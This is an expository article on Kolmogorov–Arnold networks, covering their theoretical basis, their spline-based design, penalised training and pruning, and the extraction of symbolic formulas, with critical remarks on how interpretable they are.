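# Pruned Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks and the Extraction of Symbolic Formulas

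## What a Kolmogorov–Arnold network is

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is an artificial neural network that learns a separate curve for each of its connections. Each curve maps one number to another, and the nodes only add their inputs. In the standard design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection has a single number as its weight, and the nodes apply a fixed nonlinear function. The newer design is attractive because a person can plot the one-variable curves, recognise them as functions such as a sine or a square, and so turn a trained network into a formula.

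In *KAN*, the paper that introduced these networks in their present form, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a small example in which the method works well. They generated data from the function f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²) and then treated the function as unknown. After training and pruning, their network had two inputs, one middle node and one output, joined by three connections. The curve on the connection from x looked like a sine wave, the curve from y like a parabola, and the curve from the middle node to the output like an exponential. The middle node adds sin(πx) to y², and the last connection takes the exponential of that sum. After the user named the three curves and further training set the constants, the software printed 1.0e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), which is the original function with π rounded to two decimals.

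The same researchers generalize from cases like this. In the abstract of the revised *KAN*, published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote that KANs learn interpretable curves on a graph "simple enough to be explained". Others have repeated the claim with fewer qualifications. *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials* (2025), for example, calls KANs "inherently interpretable". The claim needs testing, because the designers of the example above picked a function that three familiar curves express exactly. On other data, a network might predict well without containing the formula that produced the data, and even a correct formula might be too long for anybody to follow.

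### The theorem behind the name

The name comes from two Soviet mathematicians, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, and from a question that David Hilbert posed in 1900. Hilbert asked whether one could build every continuous function of three variables out of continuous functions of at most two, and he expected the answer to be no. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, recount how the answer turned out to be yes. Kolmogorov floated the idea in 1956, Arnold settled the three-variable case in 1957, and later that year Kolmogorov went further than Hilbert had asked, all the way down to functions of one variable. He proved that for any continuous function f of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, there are continuous one-variable functions such that

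f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ),

where p runs over the n inputs and q runs from 1 to 2n + 1.

The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem writes a continuous function f of n inputs as a sum of 2n + 1 terms. Each term passes every input through its own curve (an inner function φ), adds the results, and passes that sum through one more curve (an outer function Φ). The curves differ from term to term, so two inputs require five terms, with ten inner functions and five outer ones. Ismailov (2024) points out in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* that the inner functions are universal, so one fixed set of n(2n + 1) curves serves every continuous f, and only the outer functions change with f.

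Addition is enough even for formulas that multiply, because multiplication can be written using addition and functions of one variable. For positive numbers xy = exp(log x + log y), and for any numbers xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Liu and colleagues conclude that addition is, in a sense, the only true function of several variables. Ismailov objects that Kolmogorov's result covers only continuous functions, which excludes division wherever the divisor can reach zero, but he adds that a later generalisation covers discontinuous functions too.

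By the universal approximation theorem, an MLP with enough nodes in a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can come within any chosen error of any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, provided its fixed nonlinear function is continuous and not a polynomial. *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) contrasts this approximation with Kolmogorov and Arnold's representation, which is exact. However, Schmidt-Hieber (2020) points out in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* that the outer function can vary wildly even when f itself is smooth, and such a curve would not be recognisable as a sine or a square.

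Noorizadegan and colleagues describe KANs as "inspired—rather than dictated" by the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. A KAN learns its inner functions from data instead of taking them from a universal set, uses smooth curves, and may have any number of nodes and layers.

### Layers, edges and shapes

Researchers had tried to build networks on Kolmogorov's result well before 2024. Ji-Nan Lin and Rolf Unbehauen published on realising a Kolmogorov network in 1993, and Mario Köppen on training one in 2002. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio, however, had argued in 1989 that the theorem was irrelevant to learning because its functions need not be smooth. Most attempts to build such networks kept to the theorem's layout, with two layers of functions and 2n + 1 nodes between them. Earlier networks also had learnable nonlinear functions, and some used splines, the type of curve that KANs use. In April 2024,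 Liu and colleagues added a way to build such networks to any width and depth, with modern training methods and a procedure for extracting formulas.

The step that made depth possible was to notice that the inner and outer functions of the theorem are the same kind of object. Both are instances of what the paper calls a KAN layer. A layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs is a matrix of one-variable functions, with one function for every pair of an input and an output. An ordinary matrix multiplies each input by a number before adding; this one applies a function to each input before adding. Writing x_{l,i} for the value at node i of layer l, the rule is

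x_{l+1,j} = Σ_i φ_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i}).

Each connection is an edge of the network's graph, and φ_{l,j,i} is the edge function on the edge from node i to node j. A deeper network feeds the output of each layer into the next, so the whole network is a chain of such matrices. Because every operation in the chain is differentiable, the network can learn by backpropagation, the usual training method, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the error.

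A KAN's shape is written as a list of node counts. A KAN of shape [2,5,1] has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output. It has 2×5 + 5×1 = 15 edges, one for each of the fifteen functions in the theorem's two-input case. For n inputs, the theorem gives the shape [n, 2n+1, 1]. Liu and colleagues started their example with [2,5,1] and used a training penalty and the pruning of idle nodes to reduce it to [2,1,1], which has 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 edges.

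Some formulas are better suited to a KAN with more than two layers. For example, a [4,2,1,1] KAN can compute exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) with one layer for the squares, one for the sines and one for the exponential. The formula needs only seven of that network's eleven edges. The other four connect inputs to the wrong sum, so training has to flatten them to zero. Liu and colleagues trained this network and a two-layer [4,9,1] network on a rescaled version of the function. The three-layer network learned smooth curves and reached a lower error, while some of the two-layer network's edges learned highly oscillatory curves.

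### The curve on an edge

A computer cannot search over all possible curves, so Liu and colleagues chose splines, which have a finite number of adjustable parameters. A spline is made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly, one for each interval of the input range. The number of intervals is the grid size, G. The degree of the polynomials is the order, k, which is usually 3 (cubic). With G = 5 on the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring pieces meet at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

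In practice the software does not handle the polynomials one by one. It writes the spline as a weighted sum of G + k fixed bumps, called B-splines:

spline(x) = Σ_i c_i B_i(x).

Training adjusts the weights c_i, of which there are eight when G = 5 and k = 3. Each bump is zero outside a few neighbouring intervals (at most four for cubics), so changing one weight reshapes the curve only there.

The grid size sets how much detail a curve can hold. A finer grid lets the curve follow smaller variations in the data, including accidental ones. Liu and colleagues trained a [2,5,1] KAN on 1,000 points from their example and refined the grid in stages. The error on the training data dropped at nearly every refinement, but the error on fresh data fell and then rose, with its lowest value near G = 50. They had expected the error on fresh data to start rising at about G = 67, where the network's roughly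 15G parameters equal the number of data points. Refining the grid does not require restarting training, since one can fit a finer spline to the coarse one by least squares and continue from there.

The full edge function has a second term:

φ(x) = w_b·SiLU(x) + w_s·spline(x).

Here SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)), a fixed smooth curve that stays near zero for large negative x and approaches x for large positive x. The factors w_b and w_s are trainable. According to the paper, they are redundant in principle but help control the overall size of the function. At the start of training the spline is close to zero, so each edge is roughly a scaled SiLU. The spline then gives each edge its own shape. In a test that Liu and colleagues ran on the same example, [2,1,1] networks with a SiLU or straight-line term added to the spline had the right curves after ten training steps, while networks without such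 a term did not yet have them.

Splines cover only a bounded range, and the values arriving at a hidden node may shift out of that range during training. The software therefore moves the grid to follow them. If the values run from −3 to 3, the six grid points above become −3, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3.

KANs do not have to use splines. Noorizadegan and colleagues survey KANs that use Chebyshev polynomials, Gaussian bumps, Fourier series or wavelets instead. They treat this choice as a central design decision because it controls how smooth and how local the learned curves are, and therefore how readable they are.

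### A KAN beside a multilayer perceptron

A layer of an MLP computes z_l = σ(W_l z_{l−1} + b_l), in the notation of *DualFlexKAN* (2026), a more recent KAN variant. The matrix W_l holds one learnable weight per connection, b_l holds one learnable offset per node, and σ is a fixed function such as the hyperbolic tangent. A KAN merges W and σ into one matrix of functions.

| | MLP | KAN |
|---|---|---|
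| On each connection | a learnable number | a learnable one-variable function |
| At each node | addition, then a fixed nonlinear function | addition only |
| Theorem behind it | universal approximation | Kolmogorov–Arnold representation |
| Parameters at width N, depth L | of order N²L | of order N²L(G + k) |

A network of depth L with N nodes in every layer has N²L connections. Each connection has one parameter in an MLP and about G + k in a KAN. A [2,5,1] KAN with G = 5 and k = 3 has 15 × 8 = 120 spline weights, or 150 parameters with the two scale factors on each edge. An MLP of the same shape has 21 parameters, made up of 15 weights and 6 biases.

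Liu and colleagues reply that KANs usually need far fewer nodes. The parameter count grows with the square of the width N, so even a modest reduction in width removes many parameters. With G + k = 8, a KAN has about as many parameters as an MLP of equal depth and 2.8 times its width. If the two networks have the same shape, the KAN has the advantage of about eight times as many parameters, though it also trains more slowly.

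Liu and colleagues accept as reasonable the criticism that one can rewrite a KAN as an MLP and vice versa. If so, the case for KANs as interpretable networks has to rest on where they represent a function within the network, not on an ability to express functions that MLPs cannot. An MLP typically builds a function like sin(πx) from many nodes, each applying the same fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. A KAN may represent the whole sine on a single edge, where one plot is enough to show it.

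### Finding formulas from data

Ordinary regression fits the constants in a formula of known form, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. Many programs do this by simulating evolution. They generate expressions from operations and functions such as +, × and sin, score each expression against the data, keep the better ones, and alter and recombine them over many rounds. PySR and GPLearn work this way. Other programs, such as EQL, train a neural network whose nodes apply functions from a fixed set.

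A KAN first learns its curves without regard to which named functions they resemble. The user or the software then matches each curve against a list of named functions. Each match involves only one variable, so it is far easier than guessing a whole expression at once.

Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the search more forgiving. They say a conventional program tends to succeed or fail without a useful partial result, whereas a partly successful KAN still has curves that one can inspect and correct. If the true formula contains a function missing from the list, such as a Bessel function (a wave-like function common in physics), the spline will still approximate it, and its plot may hint at what is missing. But the same flexibility lets a KAN fit data with curves that have no short formula, which Liu and colleagues give as the reason KANs came second to last on GEOBENCH, a symbolic-regression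 benchmark.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

*KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up to the first paper, calls that paper's notion of interpretability "somewhat narrow" because it was almost entirely about extracting formulas. Systems in chemistry and biology are often too complicated to reduce to a formula, and a researcher may be well served by something less.

The least demanding sense is seeing which inputs matter, for example that y depends on x₁ and x₂ and no other measured variable. The second is seeing how the inputs combine, for example that x₁ and x₂ make separate contributions that add together, so that y = g(x₁) + h(x₂) for some curves g and h. The third is having the formula itself, such as y = sin(x₁) + exp(x₂). *KAN 2.0* ranks these from coarse and "correlational" to fine and "causal". "Causal" is too strong, because a formula that fits observations only describes how quantities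 vary together. Showing that changing one of them would change another takes further evidence, such as an experiment.

Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the others. A network with smooth but unfamiliar curves on its edges can show which inputs matter and how they combine without yielding a formula. A network can also yield a correct formula that obscures what it computes. *KAN 2.0* trained an ordinary KAN on f(x, y) = xy, and the network learned the identity ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, using two addition nodes. The graph shows sums and squares, and the paper concedes that it is "far from obvious" that the network is multiplying its inputs. To fix this, the paper introduced nodes that multiply. With one of these nodes, the network learned straight lines on all its edges and a single product.

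## From a trained network to a formula

A KAN trained only to minimize prediction error is rarely small enough to read. This training doesn't penalize extra edges, so a [2,5,1] network fitted to exp(sin(πx) + y²) can use all fifteen of its edges, although three would be enough. Someone who already knew the formula could start with a [2,1,1] network, but the purpose is to find a formula that isn't yet known.

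Liu and colleagues therefore start with a network larger than they expect to need, use a penalty during training to flatten the unneeded edge functions, then prune the network and assign symbolic formulas to the remaining curves. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), from a doctoral course at the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano, still presents this procedure, with almost the same formulas.

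### Training with a penalty

Penalising large edges requires a measure of an edge's size. In an MLP the absolute value of the weight serves, but an edge function has no single weight. Liu and colleagues use its average absolute output over the data, the edge norm:

|φ|₁ = (1/N_p) Σ_s |φ(x^(s))|,

where x^(s) is the value that reaches the edge for data point s, and N_p is the number of data points. If x and y range evenly between −1 and 1, the curve sin(πx) has an edge norm of 2/π, or about 0.64, and the curve y² has an edge norm of 1/3. The norm depends on the data as well as on the curve. If y ranged from −3 to 3 instead, the same parabola would have a norm of 3.

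A layer's L1 norm is the sum of its edge norms, |Φ|₁ = Σ_i Σ_j |φ_{j,i}|₁. An L1 penalty adds a multiple of this sum to the training loss, so an edge that does little to reduce the prediction error tends to shrink. But the sum does not depend on how the total is distributed among the edges. Three edges with norms 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have the same sum as three with norms of 1/3 each, though only the first set is close to a single edge.

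Liu and colleagues found the L1 penalty insufficient by itself and added an entropy penalty, which depends on each edge's share of the total:

S(Φ) = −Σ_i Σ_j p_{j,i} log p_{j,i}, with p_{j,i} = |φ_{j,i}|₁ / |Φ|₁.

The entropy is zero when only one edge has a nonzero norm and highest when all edges have equal norms. With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 0.39 for the norms (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and about 1.10 for (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

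In a real network, this problem appears as duplicate functions. Suppose one hidden node has the value z = sin(πx) + y² and its outgoing edge computes e^z. The network could instead use two hidden nodes that each have the value u = z/2, with outgoing edges that each compute ½e^(2u). The output and the sum of edge norms in each layer would be the same, so the L1 penalty would be equal for both versions. But the entropy would be higher with two nodes, by log 2 (about 0.69) in each layer. When Liu and colleagues trained this example without the entropy penalty, they got many duplicate functions.

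The full training objective is

ℓ_total = ℓ_pred + λ( μ₁ Σ_l |Φ_l|₁ + μ₂ Σ_l S(Φ_l) ),

where ℓ_pred is the prediction error, μ₁ and μ₂ set the balance between the two penalties, and λ sets their overall strength. The user has to choose λ. If it is too small, surplus edges survive. If it is too large, the penalty flattens edges that the formula needs, and even a moderate value pulls the surviving curves somewhat away from their best fit. The grid size matters here too. Liu and colleagues report that with a very coarse grid no single edge can bend enough, so the network combines several edges to do one edge's work, and the graph becomes harder to read.

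The L1 penalty can also be lowered without changing any prediction. Dividing all the curves that lead into a hidden node by ten, and compressing the curves that lead out of it horizontally by the same factor, cuts that node's contribution to the first layer's total to a tenth. Later releases of the software reduce this problem by dividing the spread of an edge's output by the spread of its input.

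Different KAN packages can apply different penalties. Computing the original L1 term requires the output of every edge for every data point, which takes a lot of memory. Efficient-KAN, a faster reimplementation, never stores those outputs separately. It penalises the spline weights instead, according to the *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications*. A result obtained with one package's "L1 regularisation" may therefore not hold for another's.

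### Pruning the idle nodes

After training, the user usually plots the network. The software draws each edge with an opacity of tanh(3|φ|₁), so an edge with an L1 norm of 0.5 has an opacity of about 91% and one with a norm of 0.01 has about 3%. In the worked example, four of the five hidden nodes appear inactive.

Automatic pruning applies a rule to each hidden node i in layer l. It takes the largest edge norm coming in and the largest going out:

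I_{l,i} = max_k |φ_{l−1,i,k}|₁,  O_{l,i} = max_j |φ_{l,j,i}|₁.

The node survives only if both numbers exceed a threshold, 0.01 by default. A node with negligible inputs can pass on at most a constant, and a node with negligible outputs passes on nothing. (The paper prints l + 1 instead of l in the formula for O, and the lecture notes repeat it, but in the paper's own numbering the edges that leave layer l have the index l.)

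In the example the rule removes those four nodes, and the exact threshold hardly matters. If the surviving curves were exactly sin(πx), y² and e^z, the remaining node would have an incoming score of about 0.64 and an outgoing score of about 1.85, both far above 0.01. The threshold matters more when the true formula contains a small term, because the rule treats a real effect with a norm of 0.005 the same as leftover noise. The pruned network can also be larger than it needs to be, depending on the random seed.

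### Naming the curves

The three remaining curves are still splines. To replace one with a named function, the software collects the values x that enter the edge and the values y that leave it, and compares them with each function f in a function library. A direct comparison would fail, because the network may have learned a stretched or shifted version of f. The software therefore fits four constants:

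y ≈ c·f(ax + b) + d.

Once a and b are fixed, y is a straight-line function of f(ax + b), so linear regression gives the best c and d directly. The software therefore searches only for a and b, first by trying pairs of values on a grid and then by searching more finely around the best pair.

The usual score for each match is R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than a constant. Only values very close to 1 mean much. In an example from *kan package*, the documentation for the first release of Liu and colleagues' software, a sine fitted to a random curve from an untrained network still reaches an R² of 0.81, and the software prints a warning. In the trained example, the sine is clearly the best match for the edge from x, scoring 0.9994 against 0.92 for the runner-up, a Gaussian bump.

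Users can name a curve by eye, ask for a ranked list of suggestions, or let the software accept the top suggestion for every edge. Liu and colleagues imagine a user called Alice who recognises all three curves from the plot. Fixing those names turns the network into the expression

c₃ exp( a₃[ c₁ sin(a₁x + b₁) + d₁ + c₂(a₂y + b₂)² + d₂ ] + b₃ ) + d₃.

Only twelve constants remain, four for each edge, and Alice resumes training to adjust them. Many settings give the right answer. For example, any setting works if a₁ = π, b₁, b₂ and d₃ are zero, a₃c₁ = 1, a₃c₂a₂² = 1, and c₃ exp(a₃(d₁ + d₂) + b₃) = 1. The constants on a single edge therefore mean little. The sine might have half its height, for instance, with a steeper exponential to compensate. After training, SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, combines the pieces into the printed formula.

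Liu and colleagues take the expression to be correct when its error drops to machine precision, the limit set by the computer's rounding. This is strong evidence in their example because they computed the data from a formula and added no noise. With measured data, even the true formula leaves an error as large as the noise, and several wrong formulas may fit about as well.

### Where a person decides

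Liu and colleagues compare these operations to buttons, and the user decides which one to press next. The table lists the decisions made in the worked example, with settings from the paper and from *kan package*, where a user trains the same example.

| Stage | What a person chooses | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | shape and grid size | [2,5,1] and G = 5 |
| Training | λ and the balance of the penalties | λ = 0.01; entropy weight 1 in the paper, 2 in the software |
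| Pruning | the threshold, or which nodes to keep | 0.01 |
| Naming | the function library, the search range, and which match to accept | a and b between −10 and 10 |
| Retraining | when the error is low enough | machine precision |
| Printing | the number of decimals | two |

The software's default for λ is zero, so a user who does not ask for a penalty gets none.

The choice of function library alone can determine whether the software finds the right formula. In one run of the example in *kan package*, the software uses its default library and picks a sine for x, a hyperbolic cosine for y and an arctangent for the last edge, with R² values of 0.9995, 0.9978 and 0.9997. Only the sine is correct. In a second run, the user restricts the library to exp, sin and x², and the software returns the true functions, although two of them fit slightly worse than the wrong ones did. The parabola has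 an R² of 0.9963, compared with 0.9978 for the hyperbolic cosine, and the exponential has 0.9980, compared with 0.9997 for the arctangent.

Part of the reason is that the candidates have different numbers of independent constants. An exponential has three, because e^(ax+b) = e^b·e^(ax), so b only rescales the function, as c already does. A parabola also has three, while the hyperbolic cosine and the arctangent have four. Since cosh(u) is close to 1 + u²/2 when u is small, a hyperbolic cosine can match a parabola very closely and use its extra constant to fit small errors in the spline. Ranking by R² alone will therefore tend to place cosh above x² even when x² is correct.

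Retraining on clean data would reveal the mistake. No choice of constants turns an arctangent of a sine plus a hyperbolic cosine into the original function, so the error would stay well above machine precision. A user with noisy data would not have that check. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Liu and colleagues, describes the library as "specified by human users", and in the second run the user specified exactly the three functions in the answer.

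Later releases of the software rank candidates by simplicity as well as fit. Each function in the library has a complexity value, and the software looks for the lowest value of

0.8 × complexity + 0.2 × log₂(1 + 10⁻⁵ − R²).

With the R² values above, the parabola would be chosen over the hyperbolic cosine if its complexity value were about 0.2 lower, and the exponential would be chosen over the arctangent if its value were about 0.7 lower. Lower complexity values for familiar functions make them more likely to be selected, so whoever assigns the values influences the resulting formula.

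A learned curve may also match no single entry in a library of simple functions. *KAN 2.0* gives the example of a curve whose true form is (1 − x²)^(−1/2) − 1. To find this formula, the user had to guess that the curve begins by squaring its input, fit a small [1,1,1] KAN to the curve with the first function fixed as a square, and then identify the second function.

### Scoring an edge by its effect on the output

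*KAN 2.0*, which appeared in August 2024 and later in *Physical Review X*, revised several of these steps. One revision concerns the edge norm, which measures the size of an edge's output but not its effect on later layers. In a network with two hidden layers, a node in the first may send a large signal to a node in the second whose outgoing edge is flat. The first node passes the pruning rule because it has large edges on both sides, yet nothing it computes affects the network's output.

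The replacement is the attribution score, which the software calculates backwards from the output. Let E_{l,j,i} be the standard deviation, over the data, of the output of the edge from node i in layer l to node j in the next layer. Let N_{l+1,j} be the standard deviation of the value at node j. Every output node starts with a score A of 1, and the scores of earlier edges (B) and nodes (A) follow from

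B_{l,j,i} = A_{l+1,j} · E_{l,j,i} / N_{l+1,j},  A_{l,i} = Σ_j B_{l,j,i}.

An edge thus receives the score of the node it feeds, multiplied by the size of its own variation relative to that node's. A node's score is the sum over its outgoing edges. (The formula as printed in *KAN 2.0* gives E only two indices and takes N from one layer too far on. The version here follows the paper's definitions and agrees with the software's code.)

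In the two-hidden-layer case, the flat edge has E = 0, so it scores zero. The node before it then scores zero, and so does everything that leads only to that node. Using standard deviations also matters for edges with constant output. An edge that always outputs 5 only shifts the result by a constant, and it has a standard deviation of 0 even though its edge norm is 5.

*KAN 2.0* compares the two measures on trained networks. For exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²), many first-layer edges had sizable norms but led to inactive edges, and the attribution scores gave a cleaner graph. For the other test function, (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², all four inputs matter equally. The edge norms made x₃ and x₄ look more important, but the attribution scores were equal.

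The misleading result is possible because a network can rescale a hidden node freely. If one node holds 2(x₃² + x₄²) and the next curve squares that value and divides by four, the norms of the edges from x₃ and x₄ double but their effect on the output stays the same. In the attribution score, E and N both double, so the factor cancels. If the inputs are independent and have the same distribution, each edge into a hidden node or the output has a ratio of 1/√2, so every input scores 1/2. The four scores add up to 2 because standard deviations of independent terms do not add, so the scores are not percentages of a whole.

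Users can also remove whole inputs based on the same scores. In an example from *KAN 2.0*, the function y = Σ x_i²/2^i has 100 inputs, with i running from 0 to 99, and the user keeps only the five with clearly higher scores. The pruned network is far easier to read, but it is an approximation because the other 95 inputs also affect y. They account for only about 0.1% of its variance when the inputs are independent and identically distributed. Later releases of the software prune both nodes and edges by attribution score, with default thresholds of 0.01 for nodes and 0.03 for edges. Other researchers have proposed scoring nodes with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit.

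### Nodes that multiply

A KAN without multiplication nodes can compute a product in more than one way. Liu and colleagues' network learned xy through the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²), while the network in *KAN 2.0* used a difference of two squares.

Multiplication nodes make such detours unnecessary. A layer computes its sums as before. Some sums pass unchanged to addition nodes, and the others go in pairs to multiplication nodes, each of which outputs the product of its pair. A layer with n_a addition nodes and n_m multiplication nodes therefore computes n_a + 2n_m sums. Multiplication has no trainable parameters, so the L1 and entropy penalties apply without change.

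A network with one multiplication node can compute xy with three of its five edges. Two of the four edges before the product carry x and y to separate factors, and the one after it carries the product to the output. Computing xy from (x + y)² and (x − y)² instead takes all six edges of a [2,2,1] network. The user chooses how many multiplication nodes to provide and how many factors each may take, and so is in effect guessing what kind of formula is in the data.

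### Starting from a sparse network

The penalties described above have to remove most of the edges in a fully connected network. *KAN 2.0* describes an alternative, sparse initialization, in which the network starts with few active connections. The paper also introduces a compiler that turns formulas into KANs. It converted all 120 equations in the Feynman dataset, a collection of physics formulas, and the resulting networks were typically sparse, which gives some support to sparse initialization.

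*KAN 2.0* reports that for q(E + vB sin θ), the formula for the force on a moving charge, a sparsely initialized network already resembled the final one and needed only minor adjustments, while a dense network would have needed extensive training to remove unnecessary edges. One example cannot show how often a sparse start works. The method also assumes that a formula with few connections exists, which a user studying unfamiliar data may not know.

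With the compiler, a user can also start from an approximate formula, compile it into a network, add spare nodes or layers, and train the enlarged network on data to look for corrections. The added edge functions start at zero, where their gradients vanish, so the user must perturb them slightly before training can change them.

### Finding the structure before the formula

It is sometimes easier to find out how the inputs combine than to find a formula for every curve. *KAN 2.0* provides tests for how they combine, based on derivatives of the trained network.

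A function is additively separable if it splits into a sum, such as g(x₁) + h(x₂). Its mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is then zero everywhere, because the slope in one variable does not depend on the other. If a function splits into a product, the logarithm of its absolute value splits into a sum, so the same test can be applied to the logarithm. In the worked example, exp(sin(πx) + y²) has a mixed derivative of 2πy cos(πx) exp(sin(πx) + y²), which is not always zero, so the function is not a sum of a function of x and a function of y. Its logarithm, sin(πx) + y², has a mixed derivative of zero, so the function is the product of exp(sin(πx)) and exp(y²).

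Two looser tests catch more functions:

- *Generalized separability* means that f = F(g(x₁) + h(x₂)) for some outer function F. Dividing ∂f/∂x₁ by ∂f/∂x₂ cancels the derivative of F, and what remains must be a function of x₁ times a function of x₂.
- *Generalized symmetry* means that a group of inputs affects f only through a single combination, as x₁ and x₂ do in g(x₁² + x₂², x₃). Changing x₃ may then change the length of the gradient with respect to x₁ and x₂, but not the line along which it points.

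The software can draw a tree of how the inputs combine by applying the tests to larger and larger groups of inputs. *KAN 2.0* uses this kind of result to simplify the search for a formula. For qvB/m, the user trains a large KAN, finds that the function is a product of one-variable functions, builds a second KAN with that structure fixed, and then names its curves.

These tests need only a network's outputs and derivatives, so they also work on MLPs. *KAN 2.0* reports that, after enough training, a KAN and an MLP both produced the correct tree for (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)² and for sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²). On the second function, both networks at first appeared to split into a separate factor for each input, and the correct grouping of x₂ with x₃ emerged only later. A user who stopped training early would have gotten a neat but incorrect structure from either network.

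A different technique, which rearranges the nodes in each layer to shorten the strong connections, did reveal a clearer structure in the KAN than in the MLP. One task was a majority vote among nine inputs, taken first within three groups of three and then among the groups. The groups were visible in the KAN's graph even before the rearrangement, while the MLP's overall structure was still unclear after it.

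*KAN 2.0* warns that the derivative tests can depend on the seed and on the threshold for treating a number as zero. The tests also rely on second derivatives, which training never compares with data. Adding ε sin(x/ε) to a function changes its values by at most ε but can change its second derivative by up to 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, a function accurate to within 0.01 could have a second derivative wrong by 100. *KAN 2.0* considers such extreme cases unlikely in practice but says its methods need smooth networks.

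### Comparing rival formulas

When two explanations seem reasonable, the user can try both. The software in *KAN 2.0* saves a version of the network after each change, such as a round of training or pruning, and the user can return to any saved version. The user then compares how well the alternatives fit and how simple they are. The paper calls this procedure hypothesis testing, although it involves no test of statistical significance.

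One example in *KAN 2.0* is the formula for relativistic mass, m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where m₀ is the mass at rest, v the speed and c the speed of light. The inputs included two quantities that physicists often use, β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²), and the trained network used both. The user first set the edge from γ to zero and retrained, which gave an RMSE of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ on test data. The user then returned to the saved version, set the edge from β to zero instead, and retrained, which gave an RMSE of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, about 300 times lower with the same number of edges. *KAN 2.0* concludes that γ is the better hypothesis.

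γ is a function of β at every speed, so m = m₀γ and m = m₀/√(1 − β²) are the same law, although the paper explains the network's use of β by an approximation that holds at low speeds, γ ≈ 1 + β²/2. The version with γ probably fits better because its edge needs only a straight line, whereas the edge from β has to reproduce a steepening curve with a spline. The comparison favored the form that this network could represent more accurately, and that form was available only because the user had supplied γ as an input.

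## What theory guarantees about small formulas

Pruning can uncover a small formula only if one exists. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem gives every continuous function of n inputs a graph with just 2n + 1 hidden nodes, but researchers were already disputing in the late 1980s whether that graph is useful for learning.

### The dispute of 1989 to 1991

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that Kolmogorov's theorem could help explain multilayer networks. Girosi and Poggio replied with *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant* (1989). They also set out the argument in a longer memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (1989), under the heading "An Exact Representation is Hopeless".

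Their first objection was that a network needs smooth functions to generalise from examples and tolerate noise, but the inner functions of Kolmogorov's theorem are highly irregular. Choosing better inner functions cannot always help, because Anatoli Vitushkin proved in 1954 that some functions of several variables are not combinations of differentiable one-variable functions.

The second objection was that a trainable network has units of a fixed form with adjustable parameters, whereas the form of Kolmogorov's outer functions depends on f. Poggio and Girosi pointed out that an outer function takes at least as many bits to describe as f itself. On this view, the theorem only moves the difficulty of learning f into the outer functions.

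Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, answered that both objections disappear if one asks for an approximation instead of an exact representation. Kolmogorov built each inner function by starting with a staircase and replacing each step with smaller steps, infinitely many times, which gives a curve with a fractal graph. Stopping after finitely many rounds leaves an ordinary staircase, which a weighted sum of S-shaped curves, the standard units of networks at the time, can match as closely as one likes.

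The outer functions can be approximated in the same way. The staircases divide the space of inputs into small boxes with gaps between them, and their sum sends each box to its own interval on the number line. On that interval the outer function takes the value of f at some point in the box. To deal with the gaps, Kolmogorov used 2n + 1 shifted copies of the boxes. Any point lies in a gap in at most n of the copies, so it lies in a box in most of them. With two inputs there are five copies, and any given point lies in a gap in at most two.

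Noorizadegan and colleagues credit Kůrková with the first rigorous link between Kolmogorov's theorem and standard neural networks, but the networks in her proof are neither small nor readable. She estimated that the first hidden layer needs nm(m + 1) units, where n is the number of inputs and m depends on the permitted error and on how quickly f varies. With two inputs and m = 10, that is 220 units. Plots of the curves would tell a reader almost nothing about f because the curves work like a lookup table, with the inner ones finding the right box and the outer ones returning a stored value.

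### The approximation theorem for KANs

Liu and colleagues avoided irregular functions by assuming them away. Suppose that f is exactly equal to some chain of KAN layers, of any width and depth, in which every edge function has k + 1 continuous derivatives. Their theorem then provides a constant C such that, for every grid size G, there are splines of order k that one can put on the edges of the same graph to get a network with

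max |f(x) − KAN_G(x)| ≤ C·G^(−(k+1)).

For cubic splines the exponent is −4, so doubling the grid size G divides the bound by 16. Derivatives converge more slowly because each order of differentiation raises the exponent by one. For the second derivatives used in the separability tests of *KAN 2.0*, the bound shrinks only as G^(−2).

The proof starts from the classical result that a spline's error in approximating a single curve shrinks as G^(−(k+1)). It then replaces the layers with their spline versions one at a time. Each replacement adds an error of that order, which the other layers can magnify only by a bounded factor. The total error is at most the sum of the resulting errors.

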